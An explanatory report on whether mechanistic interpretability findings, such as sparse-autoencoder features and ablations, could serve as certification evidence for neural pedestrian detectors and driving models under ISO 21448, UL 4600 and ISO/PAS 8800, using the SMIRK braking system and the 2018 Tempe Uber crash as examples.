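# Can mechanistic interpretability evidence support certification of learned perception systems?

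## Learned perception, safety cases and what it means to look inside a network

A learned perception system is a sensing component, such as a pedestrian detector, whose behaviour comes from a neural network trained on data. Cars use such systems to find people, lanes and road signs in camera images. Aircraft developers are building them to locate runways, and makers of medical devices use them to read scans. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match the correct answers for a large set of example images, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

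Somebody has to decide whether a learned perception system is safe enough to use. The evidence for that decision has mostly come from tests, in which people run the network on many images, or drive the car many miles, and count the errors. Some researchers want to add evidence from analysing the network's weights and intermediate calculations. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through the features and computations inside it.

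### From a camera image to the brakes

SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, is a useful example because its makers published the code, the data and the whole safety argument. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to run in a driving simulator and warn against ever using it in a real car (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). Its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

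The chain starts with a radar that tracks objects ahead. If the radar data imply a collision within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. That image has 752 × 480 pixels, each with three colour values, so the network receives about 1.08 million numbers. The detector is an off-the-shelf network, YOLOv5s, with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations.

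At its output, the network divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it proposes boxes that might contain a pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. A clean-up step then deletes boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one. SMIRK keeps a box only if its score is at least 0.448. Borg and colleagues chose that threshold so that the detector would produce no more than one false box per thousand development images.

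Before SMIRK brakes for a surviving box, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules catch absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if the box passes these checks, and always at full force.

A self-driving car needs a longer chain of steps. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical version. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on a map. The perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, which requires tracking them from one image to the next. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. This design is convenient for testers because perception has its own output. Testers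 can compare the estimated positions with the true positions of real people, so a missed pedestrian counts as an error even if nobody gets hurt.

End-to-end driving models, at least in their pure form, lack that convenience. Developers train the whole chain together to drive well, and the network forms whatever intermediate representations help. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat the 2024 release of version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as the turning point, when a single network running from camera input to vehicle controls replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. If such a car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, engineers cannot tell from its output alone whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and chose a bad path anyway.

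"End-to-end" has become a loose term. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that many current models keep structured intermediate stages. One influential design, UniAD, still performs detection, tracking and mapping, but trains them to serve the final plan. A tester can score those stages, although a correct detection does not prove that the planner relied on it. Other models, such as World4Drive, learn an internal picture of the scene without perception labels and produce no list of objects to check.

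### Certification and the safety case

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent assessor, that a product meets stated safety requirements. For ordinary safety-critical software, much of the work is tracing requirements to code. Engineers write a requirement, identify the lines of code that implement it, have someone review those lines, and test them. An assessor can trace from a requirement to its code or from code back to its requirement, and can therefore find code that serves no requirement.

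SMIRK's detector is required to identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, but because the detector is a trained network, this requirement can't be traced to any line of code. If the detector meets it, it does so because of some joint property of 7.5 million parameters that an algorithm set. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

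The requirement itself is also less precise than it looks. "Identify pedestrians" would be a proper specification only if someone could say which of all possible images contain one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), which discusses Bosch's experience with driving perception, argues that people can describe a road scene in terms of weather, lanes and traffic, but that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so detailed specification at that level is impossible. By a rough calculation, if each colour value has 256 levels, the number of different images SMIRK's modest camera could deliver has about 2.6 million digits. Nobody can list the right answer for each image or test more than a tiny fraction of them. Developers therefore specify what kinds of scenes the data must cover and set a statistical target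 for the error rate.

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, noted that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, was not written with data-driven AI in mind. They also said that black-box systems could not then be certified for safety. Newer standards, including SOTIF (ISO 21448) and UL 4600, rely heavily on the developer's own reasoning about why the system is safe.

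The document that holds this reasoning is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A full one is long. Even for SMIRK's single empty road, Borg and colleagues followed a method that calls for 34 separate documents and data sets. But each piece has the same build, and one strand of SMIRK's case, somewhat simplified, fits in three lines:

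- Claim: in its intended conditions, the component misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- Argument: the test images cover the relevant distances, speeds and viewing angles, show people who did not appear in training, and were in the hands of engineers who had no part in building the detector, so the miss rate in the test is a fair guide to the miss rate in use.
- Evidence: in 92,592 test images within 50 m, the component missed the pedestrian in 3.2%.

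The evidence is solid and the margin comfortable, even after counting the extra misses caused by the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images. Without that network the detector missed only 0.18%, but it produced too many false boxes to meet a separate requirement. The middle line is more worrying. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three adult figures from the simulator's catalogue and tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Testing on different figures is a sensible precaution, but whether it makes the test a fair guide to every pedestrian depends on what the network learned from the three adults, which cannot be determined from the miss rate alone.

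### Features, dictionaries and interventions

To find out what a network has learned, researchers start from its activations. Suppose a layer produces 512 numbers for a patch of an image. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and together they form a vector, a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Some neurons respond to one thing, such as a neuron whose activation is large for wheels and near zero otherwise. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes this behaviour. The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to track far more properties than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each property a direction in the space of activations, with the directions sharing neurons. Researchers call such a direction, or more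 broadly a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property of the input, a feature. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and the survey cites work in which neurons were polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each property to have its own.

If features are directions, recovering them is a problem that neuroscientists and signal engineers worked on decades ago under the name of dictionary learning. The idea fits in one formula:

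x ≈ Dz

Here x is the vector of activations, and D is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the feature directions. D has more columns than x has entries. The vector z lists how strongly each feature is present, and it must be sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero.

An invented network with two neurons and three features is enough to show why sparsity matters. Let the dictionary be:

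| | wheel | road marking | leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to both wheels and legs, so it is polysemantic, and reading it alone would be misleading. Suppose an image patch produces the activations x = (1.2, 1.6). These could represent a wheel at strength 1.2 plus a road marking at strength 1.6, or z = (1.2, 1.6, 0). They could also represent a leg at strength 2, or z = (0, 0, 2), since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both reproduce x exactly, but dictionary learning favors the second because it uses one feature instead of two. The method assumes that any one patch contains only a few of the things a network can represent, so the sparser explanation is more likely to be right.

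In a real network nobody knows D beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns it. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into z; its second half, the decoder, multiplies z by D to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z. The constant λ sets how heavily large or numerous entries count against a solution. In the toy example the two solutions score 2.8 and 2 on that sum, so the penalty picks the leg. Researchers usually fix the length of D's columns at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could cheat by shrinking z and stretching D. The penalty has a side effect, in that it also pushes down the strength of features that are plainly present, and some newer variants avoid this by simply keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero.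 Dictionaries four to eight times as wide as the layer are common, which for 512 neurons would mean 2,048 to 4,096 candidate features.

The autoencoder finds directions but does not label them, so a researcher typically collects the image patches that activate a direction most and looks for what they share. Most of this work began with language models, but it also applies to images. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes features that often correspond to an object part, a texture or an element of the scene. It also warns that looking at top-scoring images works only when a feature is tied to a particular place in the picture, and some are not. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on a network that distinguishes aircraft types and found several features that matched recognisable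 parts of an aircraft. Others were still polysemantic, so the autoencoder had not fully separated the concepts it was meant to separate.

Naming a feature establishes only a correlation, since the network may carry information about legs without using it. Researchers test for use through ablation, in which they switch off a feature or a component, run the network again and measure the change in the output. In another invented example, a pedestrian box has a confidence of 0.80 normally and 0.35 with the leg feature off. The drop of 0.45 is due to the feature, and in SMIRK it would put the box below the threshold, so the box would disappear. Sharma's experiments show how ablating a feature differs from altering the image. Blurring a patch of the image disturbs everything the network computes from that patch, whereas suppressing a feature removes a single internal quantity and leaves the image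 unchanged.

Activation patching is a subtler version of ablation in which the researcher replaces an activation with the value it took on a different input, rather than with zero. For example, a researcher could take two images of the same road, one with a pedestrian and one without, and run the network on the empty road with the leg feature's activations pasted in from the other image. If a box appears where there is nobody, that feature can drive a detection. Because the two images differ only in the pedestrian, the result is easier to interpret than that of setting the activation to zero, a value that may never occur in normal operation.

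Such tests also matter for driving models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a planner that chooses a trajectory from a single front camera. The features revealed the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was given no route labels. This shows that the tools can extract information from inside a model that has no separate perception output. But the features' responses to image edits agreed only moderately with the changes in driving caused by increasing or decreasing the same features. Some features that responded to the contents of the scene did not have a clear effect on braking.

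Features and components that work together form a circuit, a part of the network's computation graph that produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from language models. Given the sequence A B C A B, a small model predicts C. Researchers traced this to two kinds of component. The first copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. The second, at the second B, uses this information to locate C and predict it. Ablating the second kind of component impairs the ability. This is about as close as anyone has come to reading a network like a program, and the model is very small. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and they caution that other pathways often contribute to the same behaviour. There is real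 doubt about how faithfully any of these explanations describes the network.

The saliency map is a much older and simpler tool. It colours each pixel according to how much a small change there would change the network's output, which takes a single backward calculation through the network. The resulting heat map, laid over the photograph, shows where in the image the output is sensitive, but not what the network represented there. If the map highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have a feature for legs, for any pair of upright edges, or for dark cloth against pale asphalt, and each of these would fail on different people. Some versions don't reliably show even where the output is sensitive, since researchers have found maps that hardly change when they alter the network's parameters.

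### Shortcuts, and the question they raise

Dark cloth against pale asphalt would be a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real case in which image classifiers learned to identify certain fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, because people pose for photographs with a good catch in their hands. This cue works well on test photographs from the same source but would not help identify a fish in the water.

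Shortcuts weaken the middle line of a safety case because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two networks can give identical answers on every test image while one relies on something robust and the other on an accident of the data. Tests can still detect some shortcuts. About 98% of SMIRK's development images contain a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, so a network could do well in training by detecting any object standing there. To guard against this, Borg and colleagues added pyramids and cubes to the road. In roughly 6,000 test images without a pedestrian, the detector mostly ignored these shapes, which is evidence against the crudest version of the shortcut. It did draw some boxes around pyramids, which the second network then removed. But this check worked because someone had thought to include objects that are not people. Testing on pyramids can't show whether the detector relies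 on clothing, and the simulator's catalogue contains only eight people.

Some regulators already want evidence about more than a system's error rate. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires data-driven systems to build and monitor their own representation of the situation, but how to provide evidence about a neural network's representation is still an open technical problem.

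A learned perception system can have a good test record that does not by itself justify a safety claim, because inferring acceptable behaviour across the operational design domain from passed tests requires an assumption about what the network learned. The question is whether an assessor could reasonably accept the claim given additional evidence of which features the network uses and what happens when they are switched off. That evidence would have to bear on hazards the tests had not already exposed and describe what the network actually computes. It would also have to support a claim about the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which is a large inference from a feature represented as a direction in a 512-dimensional space.

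## How SOTIF and UL 4600 treat hazardous scenarios nobody has foreseen

In its tests, SMIRK's detector missed 0.18% of the pedestrians within 50 m, even though the camera worked and the processor ran the network as trained. ISO 26262 deals only with faults, so it does not cover such misses.

Those faults are either random hardware faults, such as a memory chip that corrupts a number, or systematic faults, such as a programmer's mistake in a braking threshold. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and that danger comes from deviating from it. But a trained network can be dangerous while working as built, for example if training has left it unable to recognise someone in a dark coat.

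ISO 21448 covers this remaining risk. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when nothing is broken. The standard applies to emergency systems such as automatic braking and to driving automation from simple assistance to full autonomy, and it explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes two that are typical of learned systems: unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent reactions to similar inputs. The boundary with ISO 26262 is partly a convention. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault,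 but keeps the two separate because they need different remedies.

### The crash in Tempe as a chain of causes

ISO 21448 describes how an insufficiency leads to an injury through a chain of causes and effects. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is a useful example of this chain because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before impact in detail.

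At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB, as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system changed its label for her several times and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

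Each time the system relabeled her, it also reset its tracking, so it failed to detect that she was moving into the car's path. *Blind Spot*, an account of the NTSB's timeline, reports that with 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary obstacle, then dropped the plan moments later when it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 m away, traveling at 40 mph and slowing only gradually. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically.

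| Link in the chain | Meaning | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | a specific condition of the scenario that activates an insufficiency | a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk |
| Functional insufficiency | a gap in the specification or a limit in performance | no provision for jaywalking; unstable classification; tracking that restarted with every new label |
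| Output insufficiency | the inadequate output of one element | a wrong label and a wrong predicted path |
| Hazardous behaviour | what the vehicle as a whole does wrong | driving on towards her without braking in time |
| Harm | injury to a person | her death |

Somebody normally has a chance to intervene before hazardous behaviour causes harm. The car's operator, however, was watching a video on a mobile device, as Fortune (2019) reports. ISO 21448 classes a supervising driver's inattention as indirect misuse. It prevents the driver from correcting the hazardous behaviour but does not cause it. Fortune adds that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

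The table applies the model in hindsight. ISO published its first SOTIF document ten months after the crash, and the current standard covers series-production vehicles, and Uber's car was not one. The table still shows why the standard separates the output of one element from the behaviour of the vehicle. A tester who scored detection alone would have recorded 5.6 seconds of success in detecting Herzberg. The changing labels might have been harmless if the tracker had kept her earlier positions. ISO 21448 uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness like this, which becomes dangerous only in combination with insufficiencies elsewhere.

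*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies a logical gap in the model. The definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency both depend on "hazardous behaviour", which neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. The chain is usable with the definition Putze and colleagues propose, which is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. They stress that this includes omissions, such as failing to slow down.

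In the standard's sense, an unknown hazardous scenario is one that the developers have not identified, even if it is familiar to everyone else. The Tempe crash fits this definition, although pedestrians cross outside crosswalks every day. Ordinary engineering could apparently handle the scenario once the developers knew about it. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

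### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, which gives four areas:

- Area 1, known and not hazardous. Developers try to enlarge it, and to keep it intact when they change the system.
- Area 2, known and hazardous. Developers evaluate the risk of each scenario and, where it is too high, improve the function or restrict its use.
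- Area 3, unknown and hazardous. Developers have to bring the probability of meeting such scenarios down to an acceptable level, and any that they discover move to Area 2.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous. It completes the scheme and calls for no action.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the sizes of the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not risk. One common scenario in Area 3 can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones.

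ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the standard's withdrawn predecessor, illustrates the sorting with an emergency braking system that uses radar. Manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can all produce echoes that look like an obstacle. Engineers limit the strength or duration of the braking, then test the known cases on a track, in simulation and on long drives. They eliminate every known case except a moving drink can, which they accept because a can moving in front of the car is very rare.

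A scenario in Area 2 can be unacceptable even if it is rare. Putze and colleagues quote a second condition from the 2022 edition: there must be no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A detector that fails to recognise people in wheelchairs would violate this condition even if its average miss rate were very low. But the condition covers only known scenarios, so if nobody has noticed the weakness, the same detector can meet its target because these misses are counted only in the average.

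### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 deals with Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), it requires evidence that the residual risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Nobody can list the scenarios, so their risks can't be added up one at a time. The usual approach is to sample them by driving. If a car drives far enough in representative conditions, it should meet unknown scenarios about as often as customers would. If none has caused hazardous behaviour after a long enough distance, their combined risk is probably small.

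How much testing is enough depends on two quantities. The acceptance criterion states the tolerable risk, for instance a maximum number of accidents per kilometre. The validation target is a test result that would show the system meets the criterion. Developers can justify a criterion in several ways. The French GAMAB principle requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. The ALARP principle requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

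The standard's own example concerns an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, so that the car behind runs into it. Such events should be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers already cause. With invented figures, suppose that cars in some country drive 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million km. A safety factor of two tightens the criterion to one per 4 million km. Call this rate A. If events occur independently and at a constant rate A, the chance of seeing none over a distance τ is e^(−Aτ). Setting that chance equal to α, the risk one is willing to take of passing a system that is not good enough, gives

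τ = −ln(α) / A

For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test cars must drive 12 million km without braking needlessly. If a car brakes needlessly before then, the test fails. The developers may not keep driving until the average looks better, because that would raise the chance of a bad system passing.

Annex C of the standard offers a way to shorten the distance. Needless braking does harm only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot stop in time and the collision is severe enough to count. The tolerable rate of the braking itself, R, is therefore higher than A:

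R = A / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

If a car is close behind in half of all cases, its driver fails to stop in a fifth of those, and every collision counts, then R is ten times A and the target drops to 1.2 million km. For fatal crashes, which are much rarer, the same method gives distances that no test fleet can realistically drive.

Putze and colleagues object that those probabilities are not fixed. How often somebody is close behind depends on the routes the automated car chooses, so each factor needs its own evidence. The annex also doesn't account for one kind of harm having several causes. Their replacement adds up the probabilities of every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event that could lead to the harm. The mathematics is better, but it explicitly assumes that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified, which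 one can't assume for Area 3.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) has the same limit. It proposes matching every cause in a hazard analysis to a class of scenarios, each with its own coverage level and confidence bound. This is a sensible way to track known causes, but a cause missing from the analysis gets no coverage level or confidence bound.

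Another shortcut in Annex C applies directly to pedestrian detectors. The rate of dangerous misses equals the rate of encounters with people in the car's way multiplied by the chance of a miss per encounter, and testers can estimate the two separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the criterion allows one dangerous miss per 10 million km and that encounters happen at most once per 1,000 km. The detector may then miss one encounter in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, the developers need about 37,000 encounters without a dangerous miss, if they allow a 2.5% chance of error for each estimate and so at most 5% overall. They can collect these encounters much faster in a busy city or a simulator than on ordinary drives.

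The 37,000 encounters have to resemble those that customers will have, in clothing, posture, light, background and whatever else affects the network. Tests based on distance alone must also be representative. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the formula for τ holds only if the routes sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown. But Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that ISO 21448 contains neither a measure of coverage nor a way to determine the size of the hazardous set. They then reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that comply with the standard's requirements.

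The 2022 edition has a table of 16 methods for evaluating residual risk instead of a measure. The 2019 document had 12, including long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests, simulation, comparison with existing systems, and random inputs such as flipped images. For perception, it also suggested collecting data at dusk, in the long shadows of lorries, in the spray behind a snowplough, and in Las Vegas at night, with its many light sources. These suggestions are good, but they cover only conditions that someone has thought of. For other conditions, the 2019 document relied on testing under "sufficiently random operating conditions". Randomness helps only with the factors that testers vary. A fleet that changes its routes and hours at random will still meet few wheelchairs if it avoids the streets where people use them.

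Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing the test distance, including simulated driving, Bayesian statistics and routes chosen for their difficulty. All ten had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace field testing. A subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Continental funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. A supplier would gain from cheaper testing, which makes the negative result more believable.

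ISO 21448 does not oblige a developer to count kilometres driven. Putze and colleagues note that the word "shall" appears only in its short statements of objectives, and that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy let a developer evaluate all risks qualitatively. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* gives a stricter reading, in which low risk from unknown scenarios must be proven by statistical testing. The difference matters because the standard carries legal weight. UN Regulation 157 requires assessors competent in ISO 21448 for the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, and a German regulation accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Under the looser reading, a safety argument could use other kinds of evidence, including evidence from inside the network.

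Interpretability evidence could be used in one of the 2019 SOTIF document's examples, which concerns an image recognition algorithm tested in simulation. Engineers identify what the algorithm is susceptible to "by analysis of the algorithm and its decision paths", then give extra weight to scenarios that exploit those sensitivities. In 2019 there was no established way to do this analysis for a network with millions of parameters, and the document did not offer one. An annex on training also warned of shortcuts, which it called "coincidental correlations". It suggested testing on separately collected data, which helps only if the misleading cue is absent from the new data.

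### Learning from cars in use

Testing before release leaves part of Area 3 undiscovered, and the 2022 edition added Clause 13 to deal with what turns up later. Manufacturers must define a process for monitoring the system in the field, including checking whether their estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which adapts the SOTIF model to AI-based driving, describes how issues found in operation then lead to another round of analysis, modification and testing.

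Monitoring deployed cars is probably the most productive source of unknown scenarios, because a large fleet covers in days the distance that test cars cover in years. However, people on the road are exposed to a hazard before anyone has identified it, and monitoring finds only what somebody or something notices. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes a metre away, its detector's log has no record of the pedestrian. The miss will be discovered only through another sensor, a later review of the video or a complaint.

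ISO is revising the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO's catalogue entry for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists it at an early stage. The 2022 edition remains in force until the new one replaces it. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, now covers AI in road vehicles.

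### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 addresses unforeseen hazards through the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. This American standard sets out what a safety case must address for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced the current edition, which added lorries to the standard's scope. An assessor could apply UL 4600 to the software that lost track of Herzberg, but the standard doesn't cover human supervision, so whether an operator would watch the road falls under ISO 21448.

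UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts, topics that the safety case must either address or set aside with a reason, but it prescribes no technology or accident rate. The prompts share other people's experience with a development team. A prompt about pedestrians who ignore traffic rules, for example, would have forced a team in Uber's position either to explain how its system handles them or to argue that they don't matter. A team can therefore learn about scenarios it didn't know of before any driving, but only those that somebody in the industry has already met. The standard's third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), states that its lists are not exhaustive and that design teams should add their own items.

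UL 4600 treats machine learning the same way. UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning among the standard's topics. The developer must argue that the training data, training process and tests are adequate for the claims that depend on the network, but can choose how to show this. An analysis of the network's features would be admissible, but evidence about the network's internals isn't required.

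For hazards that neither the prompts nor the tests reveal, UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a car with SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians went into service, its operator could use the radar to find pedestrians that the camera had missed and track the proportion missed. A reading of 9% would be a defeater, meaning a reason for doubt that the safety case must address, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers can also count surprises, such as objects that fit none of the system's categories. If the count per thousand kilometres does not fall, there are probably many more to come.

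An indicator can reveal a failing claim long before a crash, but it covers only claims that somebody has written down. If the safety case has no claim about clothing, no indicator will measure the miss rate for people in dark coats separately, and a low overall miss rate can hide a high one among them.

An independent assessor checks the safety case. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in 2021, that the assessor need not come from outside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment uses expertise from within the development team. The assessor reports how far the case meets the standard's requirements, and the company can keep the case itself secret.

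Conformance with UL 4600 shows that a developer has built an argument with the required parts and that an independent auditor has checked that they are there. It does not show that the vehicle is safe, and UL describes the requirements as necessary, "but possibly not sufficient", for an acceptable safety case. If a developer argues that its detector has learned what a pedestrian looks like and supports this with a good test score, the auditor can confirm that the claim has evidence attached. But it is mainly left to people who built the system to make the technical judgement of whether a test score is the right evidence for a claim about what a network has learned.

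### Where internal evidence could fit

The two standards are compatible, and Koopman describes UL 4600 as a framework into which the ISO standards fit. The two differ in the evidence they accept about unknown hazards. ISO 21448 focuses on how often the system behaves dangerously, and its most developed method for assessing this is a long enough test without an incident. UL 4600 accepts a reasoned argument that the system is safe, with indicators that can later prove the argument wrong. An incident-free test puts an upper bound on the average risk but doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. An argument can sound convincing while resting on an untested belief about the network.

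Internal evidence could help ISO 21448 most in adding scenarios to the list. The standard uses the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a suspected weakness that nobody has yet linked to dangerous behaviour. Suppose an analysis of a pedestrian detector found a feature that responds to dark cloth against pale asphalt, and switching the feature off made detections disappear. The detector's reliance on that feature would be a potential functional insufficiency. Engineers could derive the triggering condition, a person in light clothing, and test for it deliberately. If the tests confirmed that the detector misses such people, the scenario would move from Area 3 to Area 2. The rule protecting specific road users would then apply, and good average performance would not justify accepting the misses.

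In a UL 4600 safety case, the same finding would count against the claim that the detector recognises pedestrians by their shape, and it could do so before release, when there is no data yet for field indicators. A favourable finding, such as features for legs and heads, supports the claim but is harder to use, because the detector may also rely on less reliable cues that the analysis missed.

Neither standard provides a way to convert such findings into a rate. The formula for τ has no term for what a network has learned, and Betschinske and colleagues give a lower rating to any method whose effect on the validation target cannot be calculated. A team that discovers the dark-cloth feature can add light-coloured coats to its tests the same day, but searching for such features and finding none does not reduce the 37,000 encounters it must collect.

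## Do standards and authorities ask for evidence from inside the network?

A developer who found the dark-cloth feature could use it under UL 4600 or ISO 21448, but neither standard requires anyone to look for it. Newer documents specific to machine learning call for developers to analyse how a trained network can fail and, in aviation, to identify who needs an explanation of it. On a plain reading, none of them requires an analysis of features or activations for approval.

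In an ISO document, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex labelled "informative" cannot add requirements. Even requirements bind a manufacturer only if a law, an authority or a contract refers to them.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in production vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. Its introduction says that the range of applications and the pace of change make it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. It instead offers principles for building an assurance argument, in effect the part of the safety case that covers the AI.

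*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes the specification's life cycle as iterative. Developers begin the assurance argument and set safety requirements for the AI system, then collect data and train the model. Verification, safety analysis and monitoring in use follow, and developers may return to an earlier step because of the findings.

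Two of the requirements come close to calling for evidence from inside the network. One is that verification must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", according to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). A shortcut is surely an unintended property, but the requirement does not specify a method, and a developer can meet it with more tests.

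The other concerns safety analysis. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification has a cause-and-effect chain like that of ISO 21448, with AI errors as one of its links. Developers must identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies. Whether they must examine the network's internals depends on how they describe an insufficiency. The definition in ISO 21448 requires only a limit in performance, such as "misses people in pale coats". Identifying the mechanism behind that limit, such as "relies on a feature for dark cloth", would help an engineer predict other misses.

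Annex D treats explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems. Annex G covers design and development measures, and in ISO's August 2024 draft it has headings for verifying feature selection, for saliency maps and for "interpretable latent features". The last of these is the closest the specification comes to mechanistic interpretability. Both annexes are informative, so a developer can ignore these measures and still conform.

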